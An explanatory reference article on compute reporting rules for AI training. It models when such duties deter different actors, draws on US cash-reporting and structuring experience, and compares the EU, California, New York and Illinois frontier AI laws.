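# Which actors can compute reporting rules deter?

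## What do compute reporting rules ask for, and of whom?

A compute reporting rule is a legal duty to tell a public authority about an AI model, a training run, a cluster of chips or a customer above a set size. "Compute" means computing power. Governments use it to decide when the duty applies because the most capable AI models have generally taken the most computing power to train, and because computing power is easier to count than talent or ideas. Some rules place the duty on the company that trains the model, and others on the company that owns the chips, often a cloud provider that rents computing capacity to customers.

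Compute reporting rules constrain a well-known company more than a group that no authority can identify, because a company with offices, investors and customers has much more to lose from hiding a training run. New methods of spreading one run over many sites may let more actors train a powerful model without a single large, conspicuous building.

### Measuring training compute

Developers train a model by adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts its training data well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), each a single addition or multiplication. Training a language model takes roughly six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. INTELLECT-1, a model from the startup Prime Intellect, has 10 billion parameters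 and was trained on 1 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development, gives the same figure. The largest models of late 2025 took more than a thousand times as much.

FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures how fast a chip works. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled, so FLOP per second corresponds to the car's speed. Multiplying FLOP per second by the training time in seconds gives the total FLOP. Epoch AI puts the useful speed of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta at about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second, so 100 days of training there would use roughly 2.6 × 10²⁷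 FLOP.

Data centres use many kinds of chip, so analysts convert them into a common unit based on Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* calculates H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is rough because a chip's usefulness depends on the task.

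Regulators and developers have no agreed standard for what counts as training compute. Most estimates count only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a broad range of data, and leave out test runs and later refinement. The EU's AI Act counts compute from all activities meant to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and generating artificial training data. The same work could therefore produce different totals under different rules.

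### Why large training runs have been easy to see

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) makes the standard case for regulating AI through its hardware. Unlike data and algorithms, which anyone can copy once they are public, chips are physical objects that inspectors can count and owners can refuse access to, and two users cannot run the same chip at full capacity at once. Chip production also depends on a few companies. When the paper was published, Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for designing data-centre AI chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactured most of the advanced ones, and only the Dutch firm ASML built the machines TSMC relied on to make them.

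Ownership of compute is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. But the companies that own chips are often not the ones that use them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, which is one reason drafters might require reports from chip owners as well as renters.

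Large clusters also use a lot of electricity. Sastry and colleagues estimate that 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling and networking, and sites have grown much larger since 2024. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the Anthropic–Amazon site at New Carlisle first, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware as of November 2026. That is more than the city of San Diego's average draw of roughly 800 megawatts. Building at that size takes land, permits and cooling plant, and outsiders with no legal powers can follow the work. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes a public database that its staff compile from satellite images, permits and other open sources. Their power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time.

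These methods have limits even when operators are honest. Smaller data centres, especially those under 100 megawatts, are harder to find, and together they can use a significant amount of power. Photographs of a building also can't be used to learn about the models inside it, because a job may use only part of a site that hosts dozens of unrelated jobs. An authority has to learn about the models from someone with inside knowledge, and reporting rules exist to supply that information.

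### Model, cluster and entity thresholds

Lawmakers who want reports on large projects have to define "large", and they have done so in three ways.

A model threshold applies to the compute used to train a single model. The EU AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and its developer must notify the European Commission. Developers can estimate training compute before they start and regulators can check it afterwards, while universities and small firms stay well below the threshold. But a fixed threshold becomes outdated as algorithms improve. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that better algorithms are worth a doubling of training compute about every nine months. If that pace held for three years, a developer could match the performance of a 10²⁵ FLOP model with a sixteenth of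 the compute, and the new model would fall below the threshold. Some specialised models could also do serious harm despite needing little compute. The paper therefore recommends treating the threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny" and updating it over time.

A cluster threshold applies to a group of chips, whatever their owner does with them. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, required reports on clusters able to perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second. Because chips can be counted before any training begins, an authority learns early who could train a large model, though not who is actually training one.

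An entity threshold depends on the size of the developer. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 combines one with a model threshold, reserving its heaviest duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Revenue appears in a company's accounts and does not shrink when algorithms improve. But it is only a rough indicator of what a company trains, and a young company can spend a great deal of investors' money on compute before it earns any revenue.

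### A duty to report, a licence, a ban and an export control

Suppose a company plans a training run above a model threshold. Under a duty to report, it must inform the authority but can then go ahead. Failing to report is an offence, but the training itself is lawful. Under a licensing rule, the company must wait for permission, which the authority may refuse or grant on conditions. Under a ban, the run is illegal even if the company reports it.

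An export control applies earlier than a reporting rule and to a different party, the seller of the chips. A government forbids sellers to ship certain chips to certain countries or buyers, or requires them to get a licence first, so the would-be developer may never obtain the hardware. Sastry and colleagues sort measures by the capacity they give a government: visibility (knowing who is developing what), allocation (influencing who gets compute) and enforcement (making sure that people comply). A reporting rule provides visibility, while an export control changes allocation and can hinder an actor who would never have filed a report.

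### Training in many places at once

In ordinary training, thousands of chips work in near lockstep in one data centre. In one common arrangement, several groups of chips each hold a full copy of the model and process a different portion of the data. Each group calculates how its portion would change the parameters, the groups combine their results, and all the copies receive the same small update before processing more data. *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes chips exchanging updates several times a second. Only very fast connections can carry that traffic, which is a large part of why developers have built such big sites.

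Distributed training can let sites exchange updates less often. Each site starts with an identical copy of the model and its own share of the data, then trains alone for a fixed number of steps, H. It then sends the other sites the difference between its new parameters and its starting ones. The sites average these differences, apply the average to the shared starting model, and begin the next round from the result. The best-known version is DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which cuts the number of exchanges by roughly a factor of H, as *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains. DiLoCo's inventors used up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of performance. The loss comes from averaging copies that have each learned something slightly different, and it grows with the number of sites.

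Writers on policy often conflate distributed and decentralised training, which Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) propose keeping apart in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*. In their terms, distributed training takes place across physically distant sites under one coordinating party. Decentralised training uses hardware that many parties contribute, and no single party controls the run. They classify known models by the number of locations and contributors: xAI trained Grok 3 in one place, OpenAI coordinated the training of GPT-4.5 across several data centres, and INTELLECT-1 drew on many contributors in many places. Usage has not settled, however. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* calls a run across a dozen large sites "decentralized", while Kryś and colleagues would call it distributed.

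A company that trains a model across five data centres is still a single company that an authority can ask for a report, whereas a fully decentralised run might have no one to ask. The company may be spreading out its training because it has become difficult to find enough electricity in one place. Kryś and colleagues noted that, as of 2025, no training project was fully decentralised, though some developers had made that their goal. They also warned that both kinds of training make compute structuring (splitting a run into parts that each stay below a reporting threshold) more feasible.

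### Four classes of actor, and reach

An actor's budget limits what it can train, so a sensible first step is to sort actors by how much they can spend on compute.

| Class | Spending on compute | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Small actor | Up to about $10 million | A university group, a hobbyist collective, a new startup |
| Intermediate actor | About $10 million to about $1 billion | A well-funded startup, a mid-sized technology firm, a rich criminal organisation |
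| Frontier company | More than about $1 billion | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic |
| State actor | Any amount | A government, or a project it directs, inside or outside the reporting regime |

The dollar boundaries are a working choice made for this reference and don't come from any law. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Both fall within the intermediate range, but they exclude the experiments that precede a final run, which can cost more than the run itself. Spending in the top class can be far above its lower boundary. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a comparable RAND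 ranking for cyber operations, with five levels of attacker capacity that range from an amateur with up to $1,000 to a top-priority state operation with up to $1 billion.

Whether a reporting rule will work on an actor depends on its budget and on reach, an authority's ability to identify the actor and impose a loss on it. Suppose a startup and a front company abroad each have $50 million for compute, and the front company's real owners appear on no register. Both could afford the same training run. The startup has named directors, a bank account, investors who could learn of a violation, and probably a product to sell in the country whose law it would be breaking. If the authority fines the front company, the owners can abandon it and lose little beyond the name. The front company could also be a state actor, with a foreign government behind it, and the authority may have no way of knowing.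 Sastry and colleagues similarly note that criminals and hostile states that might steal a model are difficult to monitor and less constrained by legal penalties.

Reach is a matter of degree, and an authority can have one part of it without the other. It may know who runs a foreign laboratory but have no way to punish them, or it may have every power it needs over a domestic group it has never heard of. It can also reach some actors indirectly. If a foreign developer rents chips from a domestic cloud provider, the authority can fine the provider, and the provider can cut the developer off in the middle of a run.

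## When does a duty to report deter anyone?

A developer will hide a training run if hiding is worth more to it than reporting. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) applies this reasoning to every kind of offence, including murder, tax evasion and traffic violations. Becker argues that people become criminals because their costs and benefits differ from other people's, not because their basic motives do. This approach probably suits companies better than burglars, since a company is more likely to estimate what a rule will cost.

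### Gains, costs and penalties

Becker gives the expected utility of an offence as

EU = p · U(Y − f) + (1 − p) · U(Y)

Here p is the chance of conviction, Y is the income from the offence, f is the punishment expressed in money, and U is the value the offender places on a given sum. Some offenders are risk-neutral, meaning a one-in-ten chance of losing $1,000 bothers them as much as a certain loss of $100. For them, the formula reduces to Y − pf.

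For a reporting rule, Y has two parts. Let B be what an actor gains by avoiding the rule and E the extra cost of hiding, so that Y = B − E. Let S be the loss that an authority can make the actor bear, and let p now stand for the chance of detection. Hiding pays if B − E − pS is greater than zero, or in other words if

B > E + pS

Rearranging gives the chance of detection at which the actor is indifferent between hiding and reporting:

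p* = (B − E) / S

The authority deters the actor if the chance of detection, p, is above p*. If hiding costs the actor more than it gains (B is less than E), p* is negative and the actor reports even with no chance of detection. If B − E is larger than S, p* is above 1 and even certain detection would not deter the actor.

The probability p is the actor's own estimate, so even an excellent detection system deters only actors who have heard of it. It must also include the chance that detection leads to a penalty, because an authority that finds a violation and does nothing imposes no loss. S covers much more than fines. Becker converts a prison sentence into money by adding the earnings a prisoner loses to the value the prisoner places on freedom, so the same sentence is a larger loss for someone with a higher income. For a company, S would also include the customers, contracts and investors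 it loses when the violation becomes public.

### Three invented companies

The numbers below are invented, and only the differences between the rows matter.

| Actor | B | E | S | p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident firm | $30 million | $20 million | $40 million | 0.25 |
| Front company | $30 million | $20 million | $2 million | 5 |
| Frontier company | $200 million | $2 billion | Any amount | Below 0 |

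The resident firm is based in the country that made the rule. It would gain $10 million by hiding and lose $40 million if caught, so it reports as long as it thinks the chance of detection is above one in four.

The front company has the same plans and budget, but the authority can take only $2 million from it. Even if the authority were certain to catch it, the company would still come out $8 million ahead. Better detection therefore can't deter the company, though it might help in other ways, such as by letting the authority warn a cloud provider.

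The frontier company would gain more from avoiding the rule than either of the others, yet it complies even without enforcement. Its runs are so large that hiding one would mean giving up its usual sites and suppliers, a loss ten times as large as the gain. This holds only for its largest runs. If the company wanted to hide a side project just above the threshold, its E might be close to the resident firm's, and the authority would need some chance of catching it.

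The results also change considerably with the inputs. If the resident firm's cost of hiding fell from $20 million to $5 million, p* would rise from 0.25 to about 0.63. If the same firm were close to bankruptcy, with only $12 million left to lose, p* would be about 0.83 even if hiding still cost $20 million. So an authority can't assume that a company it deterred last year is still deterred.

### Why a larger penalty may not help

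Raising a penalty is usually cheaper than raising the chance of detection. Detection takes inspectors, courts and equipment, while a fine is a transfer that costs society almost nothing beyond the expense of collecting it. Becker shows that if offenders are risk-neutral, an authority can cut the probability of detection (p), raise the fine (f) in proportion, and save money on enforcement without weakening deterrence. Taken to its limit, the argument implies very large fines and hardly any inspectors. Legislators may find it attractive because they can raise a statutory fine without spending anything.

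The argument breaks down when the fine is larger than the offender can pay. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof. If F is the fine in the statute and A is the value of the assets that the authority can reach, the penalty that counts is the smaller of the two:

S = min(F, A)

The front company's A is $2 million, so a $2 billion fine deters it as poorly as a $2 million fine. Money held abroad or through other companies doesn't count towards A. A foreign government could be enormously wealthy and still have an A near zero, because no domestic court can collect from it.

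An authority can sometimes impose penalties other than fines. It could seize chips in a domestic data centre even without knowing who ultimately owns them. Prison also raises S above what a company can pay, provided the authority can arrest the people responsible. If the owners and the hardware are both abroad, it has neither option.

The asset limit is one reason to spend on detection before raising penalties. Once a fine has reached A, doubling it doesn't increase the expected loss, but doubling a low chance of detection still doubles that loss. Studies of ordinary crime give a second reason. Becker reports that people with judicial experience commonly believe the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity, and he cites two supporting studies from the 1960s, by Smigel and Ehrlich. They used data from US states on seven felonies, from homicide to car theft. Offences fell as either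 the chance or the severity of punishment rose, and the chance usually had the larger effect.

In Becker's theory, this result means that offenders like taking risks. Equal percentage increases in p and f would deter a risk-neutral offender equally, and the increase in f would deter a risk-averse one more. Evidence about robbers and car thieves may therefore be a poor guide to the behavior of a risk-averse company with a legal department, which a large fine might well deter. I'd put more weight on the asset limit, which applies whatever the offender's attitude to risk.

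An authority can also weaken deterrence by punishing the wrong people. Suppose that developers who report honestly still face a chance p₀ of the same penalty because the authority makes mistakes. Reporting then has an expected cost of its own, and hiding pays if

B > E + (p − p₀)S

A duty to report deters a developer only through the difference between its chance of being penalised if it hides and its chance if it reports. If the authority penalises 30 percent of developers who hide and 10 percent of those who report, the difference is 0.2. This is below the resident firm's threshold of 0.25, so the firm hides.

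### What happens after the report

A $30 million gain from not reporting makes sense only if the resident firm expects the report to lead to something worse than paperwork. If the rule requires only a report, a firm that hides avoids some paperwork and a small risk that a commercial secret will leak. If avoiding these is worth $1 million to the firm, and hiding still costs $20 million, it will report even without inspectors or penalties.

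Suppose instead that the authority bans the runs it learns about. Filing the same form then costs the firm much more, so its B goes back up to $30 million and the authority again needs a detection chance above 0.25.

Many rules would fall between the two, because a firm may be unsure what the authority will do with its report. Let q be the firm's estimate of the chance that reporting leads to a ban. Then B is $1 million plus q times the other $29 million. With no enforcement, the firm reports if q is below about 0.66. If hiding cost only $5 million, it would hide once q passed about 0.14. A government that wants candid reports therefore has to use them carefully, especially if hiding is cheap.

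The front company may not respond to a mild rule at all. If its owners are under sanctions, they fear the report itself, so their B stays high even if the authority promises never to ban a run. A reporting duty alone can bring in the resident firm with little effort but miss the actor the authority most wants to know about.

### How falling costs add more actors

The deterrence condition applies to one actor at a time, but the number of actors also changes. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a RAND study (Sytsma, 2026), models what happens as a dangerous capability becomes cheaper. Each actor compares the value of the capability with the cost of acquiring it. Once a frontier developer has demonstrated the capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. More actors then want it than the authorities will tolerate, and the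 authorities have to hold back a growing number.

Tools that raise the cost of a capability, such as export controls and cloud access rules, change the decision only for actors who value it at close to what it costs. Suppose four actors value a capability at $900 million, $250 million, $150 million and $60 million. It costs $200 million, so only the first two want to buy it. A control that raises the cost by half, to $300 million, deters only the actor with the $250 million valuation. The actor with the $900 million valuation still buys, and the other two would not have bought anyway. If the underlying cost later falls to $50 million, the same control raises it to $75 million and deters only the actor with the $60 million valuation.

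If the cost halves every h months and a control multiplies it by k, the control delays a given actor by h × log₂ k months. According to the research cited earlier, algorithmic progress alone has halved the compute needed about every nine months. At that rate, a control that doubled the cost would delay the actor by nine months, and one that quadrupled it would delay the actor by 18. Cheaper hardware would shorten both delays.

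Sytsma argues that these controls may not contain a capability permanently, and treats them as a way to gain time. A regime can weaken even if its policies stay the same. It fails only if three conditions hold at once, and policy can influence two of them. Governments can extend the period of control by investing in kinds of enforcement whose costs grow slowly as the number of actors rises. Sytsma argues that they should use that time to build defences around the other inputs someone needs to turn an AI capability into a harm.

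Growth in the number of actors can also weaken deterrence. Suppose an authority's staff can detect 40 percent of hidden runs when watching ten firms. If the number of firms doubles and the staff doesn't grow, p might fall to about 20 percent, and the resident firm would begin to hide even though its own finances hadn't changed. Sytsma's framework is stylised, so it supports the direction of this argument but doesn't predict when a real regime would fail.

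### Cash reports and who avoids them

No government has run a compute reporting rule for long enough to test whether it deters anyone, but the United States has required reports of large cash transactions since the 1970s. Banks, casinos and money services businesses (such as currency exchanges and cheque cashers) must file a report when a customer's cash transactions exceed $10,000 in a day. They filed roughly 167 million reports in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

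A bank customer can avoid a report by splitting one large cash transaction into several small ones. US law calls this structuring and makes it an offence even if the money came from a legal source. Compute structuring is the same tactic applied to a training run. According to TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the inspector general who oversees the US tax service, the government must prove that the customer split the transactions, knew that banks have to report cash above $10,000, and meant to prevent a report. The Supreme Court ruled in 1994 that the government also had to prove the customer knew structuring was illegal, but Congress then changed the statute to remove that requirement.

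People have adapted to the rule on a large scale. Officials at most of the law enforcement agencies that GAO interviewed said criminals know about the reports and change their behaviour to avoid them. Many officials counted this as a success, because a criminal who splits deposits creates a pattern that a bank may notice. Banks must also report suspicious activity, and financial institutions recorded more than 900,000 structuring activities in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023. These are suspicions, not proven offences, but they suggest that making structuring a separate offence gives investigators something to pursue when the main report is never filed.

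Some people who change their behavior to avoid a report have nothing criminal to hide. Many bank and credit union representatives told GAO that customers who seem uncomfortable giving personal details will cancel a large transaction or break it up. These customers may gain only a little privacy (B), but splitting a deposit takes only a few extra trips to the bank (E). Splitting a training run takes money and engineering skill, so fewer developers should do it merely because they would rather not report.

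Cash reporting also has the advantage that the bank files the report, and a bank has little to gain from protecting a customer and much to lose by staying silent. Under a model threshold, the developer reports on itself. Rules that require cloud providers to report are closer to cash reporting, although a provider with one very large customer might have more reason to stay silent than a bank with millions of small ones.

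### Who was caught

TIGTA examined a random sample of structuring investigations from fiscal years 2012 to 2014 in which the tax service's criminal investigators had seized assets through civil procedures. The auditors could establish the source of the money in 278 cases. In 252 of them (91 percent), they found no evidence that it came from crime or that the owner had used it for any other illegal activity. Most of the owners were businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as shops, restaurants and petrol stations. The investigators established tax violations in only 21 of the 252 cases. In the other 231, the government kept $17.1 million, an average of about $74,000 per case.

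Investigators mostly relied on the pattern of transactions to justify a seizure, and interviewed the owner afterwards. In 54 investigations the owner gave a realistic defence or explanation, and in 43 of those the auditors found no evidence that anyone had considered it. Only one of the 252 owners took a case as far as a judge's decision, and she won because the government had filed too late.

The deterrence condition helps to explain the pattern. A shopkeeper with a bank account in his own name is easy to identify, and the government can freeze the money in it. His p and S are therefore both high, even if the law was not aimed at people like him. TIGTA suggests that some prosecutors' offices encouraged quick seizures and negotiated settlements, which used few resources. Agencies that took part in a case could also ask for a share of the proceeds. A compute authority could likewise end up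 pursuing filing errors by well-known firms because those cases are easy to win.

The 91 percent figure covers only one agency's civil seizures in cases where structuring was the main legal basis, so it doesn't show that cash reporting catches mainly innocent people. Prosecutors with evidence of drug trafficking might have used money-laundering law instead, and those cases would not appear in the sample. An audit of seizures also misses criminals who gave up on using banks.

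The tax service announced in October 2014 that it would stop seizing legally earned money for structuring alone, except in special circumstances. The number of investigations with civil structuring seizures had already fallen from 241 in fiscal year 2012 to 171 in 2014, and it fell to 22 in 2015.

### What the reports cost and what they are used for

Estimates of the cost of filing a report vary widely. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, estimated that each one takes about eight minutes, and GAO calculated from FinCEN's figures that a report costs about $3.40. Three bank and credit union representatives thought FinCEN's estimates were reasonable. Others put the cost at $10 to $81, partly because managers and compliance staff review the forms. Institutions filed 20.9 million reports in fiscal year 2023, so the total would be about $71 million at $3.40 each and more than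 $200 million at $10.

From 2014 to 2023, police and prosecutors used FinCEN's portal to access only about 5.4 percent of the reports filed in those years, though some agencies also use copies on their own systems. About 35 IRS cases a year began with one of these reports in fiscal years 2020 to 2022. Yet an estimated 91 percent of agencies with direct access called the reports important to their work. Investigators mostly use them to look up people they already suspect. About 64 percent of agencies said they could have worked with similar efficiency using suspicious activity reports instead.

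A compute authority would receive far fewer reports than an authority that collects cash reports, so its staff could plausibly study every one. Even a thorough report would cost little compared with a training run costing tens of millions of dollars. Cost per report is therefore a weaker objection to compute reporting rules than to cash reporting rules, unless drafters set the threshold so low that it covers universities and small firms.

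Exemptions have reduced the number of cash reports less than one might expect. Banks may exempt some low-risk customers, but representatives of large and regional banks told GAO that they seldom do so, because an exemption takes more time and carries more compliance risk than filing a report. An exemption from a compute rule would have the same weakness if a developer had to prove every year that it still qualified.

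The cash threshold has also gone out of date, but in the opposite direction from a compute threshold, because inflation pushes more ordinary transactions above it. The Treasury set the threshold at $10,000 in 1972, and by 2023 it would have needed to be about $72,880 to keep pace with prices. GAO estimates that adjusting it for inflation would have cut reports by at least 90 percent in every year since 2014. But about 76 percent of law enforcement agencies thought a higher threshold would make it harder to fight crime.

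US policymakers are working to raise the reporting threshold, but they have also lowered it for some businesses. A Senate bill from October 2025, described in Mondaq's *The "Streamline Act" Seeks To Raise Reporting Thresholds*, would raise the threshold to $30,000. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that his department was working on increases that would take account of how long a bank has known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*. The same month, FinCEN renewed an order that lowers the threshold to $1,000 for money services businesses in parts of Texas and New Mexico, where it sees a high risk of laundering by drug cartels. Each such order lasts up to 180 days, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses*. People can split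 transactions to stay under the lower threshold too, and FinCEN is encouraging businesses to report transactions that customers seem to have split to stay below $1,000.

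## Which actors do current domestic rules reach?

In practice, current compute rules mainly reach companies that release models openly under their own names. The EU's AI Act and California's law are in force, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. All four use training compute to decide which developers have duties. These rules are much newer than the cash reporting that US banks have done for half a century, and none could have led to a fine before January 2026.

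| Law | Fines possible from | Model threshold | Reports go to | Maximum fine | Actors who risk a fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2026 | 10²⁵ FLOP | European Commission | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Frontier companies, and intermediate actors that release a large enough model in the EU |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation | Frontier companies and intermediate actors with revenue above $500 million |
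| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | 10²⁶ FLOP | An office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | As in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Emergency management agency and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | As in California |

### The European Union

Of the four laws, only the AI Act requires a developer to report that a model has crossed a compute threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also keep technical documentation that includes the training compute. Its other duties include testing the model for weaknesses, reducing the risks, protecting the model from cyberattack and reporting serious incidents, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار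 الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Releasing the model under an open licence doesn't remove these duties.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for AI models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine the developer (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is €15 million for companies with a turnover of up to €500 million, and 3% of turnover for companies above that. A startup with almost no revenue could therefore be fined up to €15 million, and a company with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 mainly postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI and left the Act's core requirements unchanged, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

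The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining these powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set of requests concerned safety and security, and its recipients reportedly included developers of some of the most advanced models. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. Arab 48 reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients. A request doesn't mean the Commission has found a violation.

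These companies could not hide by ignoring the AI Office, because anyone who sells a model in Europe has to advertise it. A developer that trains a model only for its own use does not have to advertise it. It could also fall outside the Act's duties, even if its training compute is far above 10²⁵ FLOP, because those duties apply to providers that put a model on the EU market. The Act also excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not reach many of the state actors that other governments would most like to know about.

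### California, New York and Illinois

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. The governor had vetoed a stricter bill a year earlier. SB 53's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the developer's own later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward). A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

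Neither class of developer has to tell California that it is training a model or how much compute it has used. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a model, and must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and send the office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

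Only large developers face the civil penalty. If a startup with $400 million in revenue trains a model above the threshold and fails to report an incident, it has broken the law, but the attorney general can't seek the $1 million penalty from it. New York and Illinois have the same gap. These provisions impose no penalty on a company below the revenue line, even if the authority is certain to detect the violation.

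The first version of New York's RAISE Act defined large developers by compute and allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, an amendment then adopted California's revenue-based definition and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. The text in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) is still stricter than California's in some respects. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, and large developers must file a disclosure statement before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. A developer that fails to file can owe $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

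The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains almost the same incident deadline, filing duty and penalties. It also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out that California and New York have no such requirement.

The disclosure statements could help an authority trace who controls a developer. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns 5 percent or more, along with former owners from the previous five years. This information would be most useful for a front company with hidden owners, but only large developers have to file, and a front company is unlikely to have $500 million in revenue.

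New York and Illinois define a "person" broadly enough to include a group acting in concert, so members of a loose collective might count as a single developer. The definition covers only nongovernmental groups, so it excludes government projects. The laws also give cloud providers no duty of their own. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a company that only hosts other developers' models is not a frontier developer. These laws therefore don't require any intermediary to report on its customers, the way banks must report their customers' cash transactions.

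State laws cover limited territory, but a developer that wants American customers can hardly avoid all three states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the laws are similar enough to act as a national standard in practice. That applies to developers who sell nationwide, but it has little bearing on a developer that operates elsewhere and has no customers.

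### The federal rule that disappeared

For about 15 months, the United States required companies to report large training runs. President Biden imposed the requirement in October 2023 through Executive Order 14110, using the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department about current or planned training of models above 10²⁶ operations, including how they protected the models and what safety tests had found. The threshold was lower, at 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

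Anyone who acquired or possessed a cluster above the order's threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second had to report its location and total computing power. The order defined a cluster as machines joined by a fast network in a single data centre. That definition suited the large sites of 2023 but would have been a poor fit for a training run spread across several sites.

In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have turned these duties into quarterly reporting requirements. The department had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The order was therefore in force too briefly to show whether companies would have reported accurately or whether the government would have noticed if they hadn't.

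In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft replacement covering developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained the most powerful models. It proposed audits every six months and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). At that rate, a violation that lasted a year could cost up to $365 million, enough to matter even to a frontier company. The draft would also have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build models.

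The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which its sponsors introduced in July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the act would replace the three state laws with federal rules, and that its duties would depend on what a system can do. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cited a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the bill by 1 December so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. The bill had not passed by then. The Commerce Department issued an interim rule in November on Chinese developers' use of rented chips abroad, but that rule is an export control.

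### Thresholds in chips and dollars

Few people can picture 10²⁶ operations, so it helps to convert the thresholds into hardware. The table assumes that an H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second (its rate for 16-bit arithmetic), that training uses 40 percent of this on average, and that a run lasts 100 days. One H100 then performs

989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP

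where 8.64 × 10⁶ is the number of seconds in 100 days. The cost column assumes a rental price of $2 per H100 per hour, chosen for illustration.

| Run or cluster | H100s | Training compute in 100 days | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster of 16 H100s (a proposed treaty limit) | 16 | 5.5 × 10²² FLOP | $77,000 |
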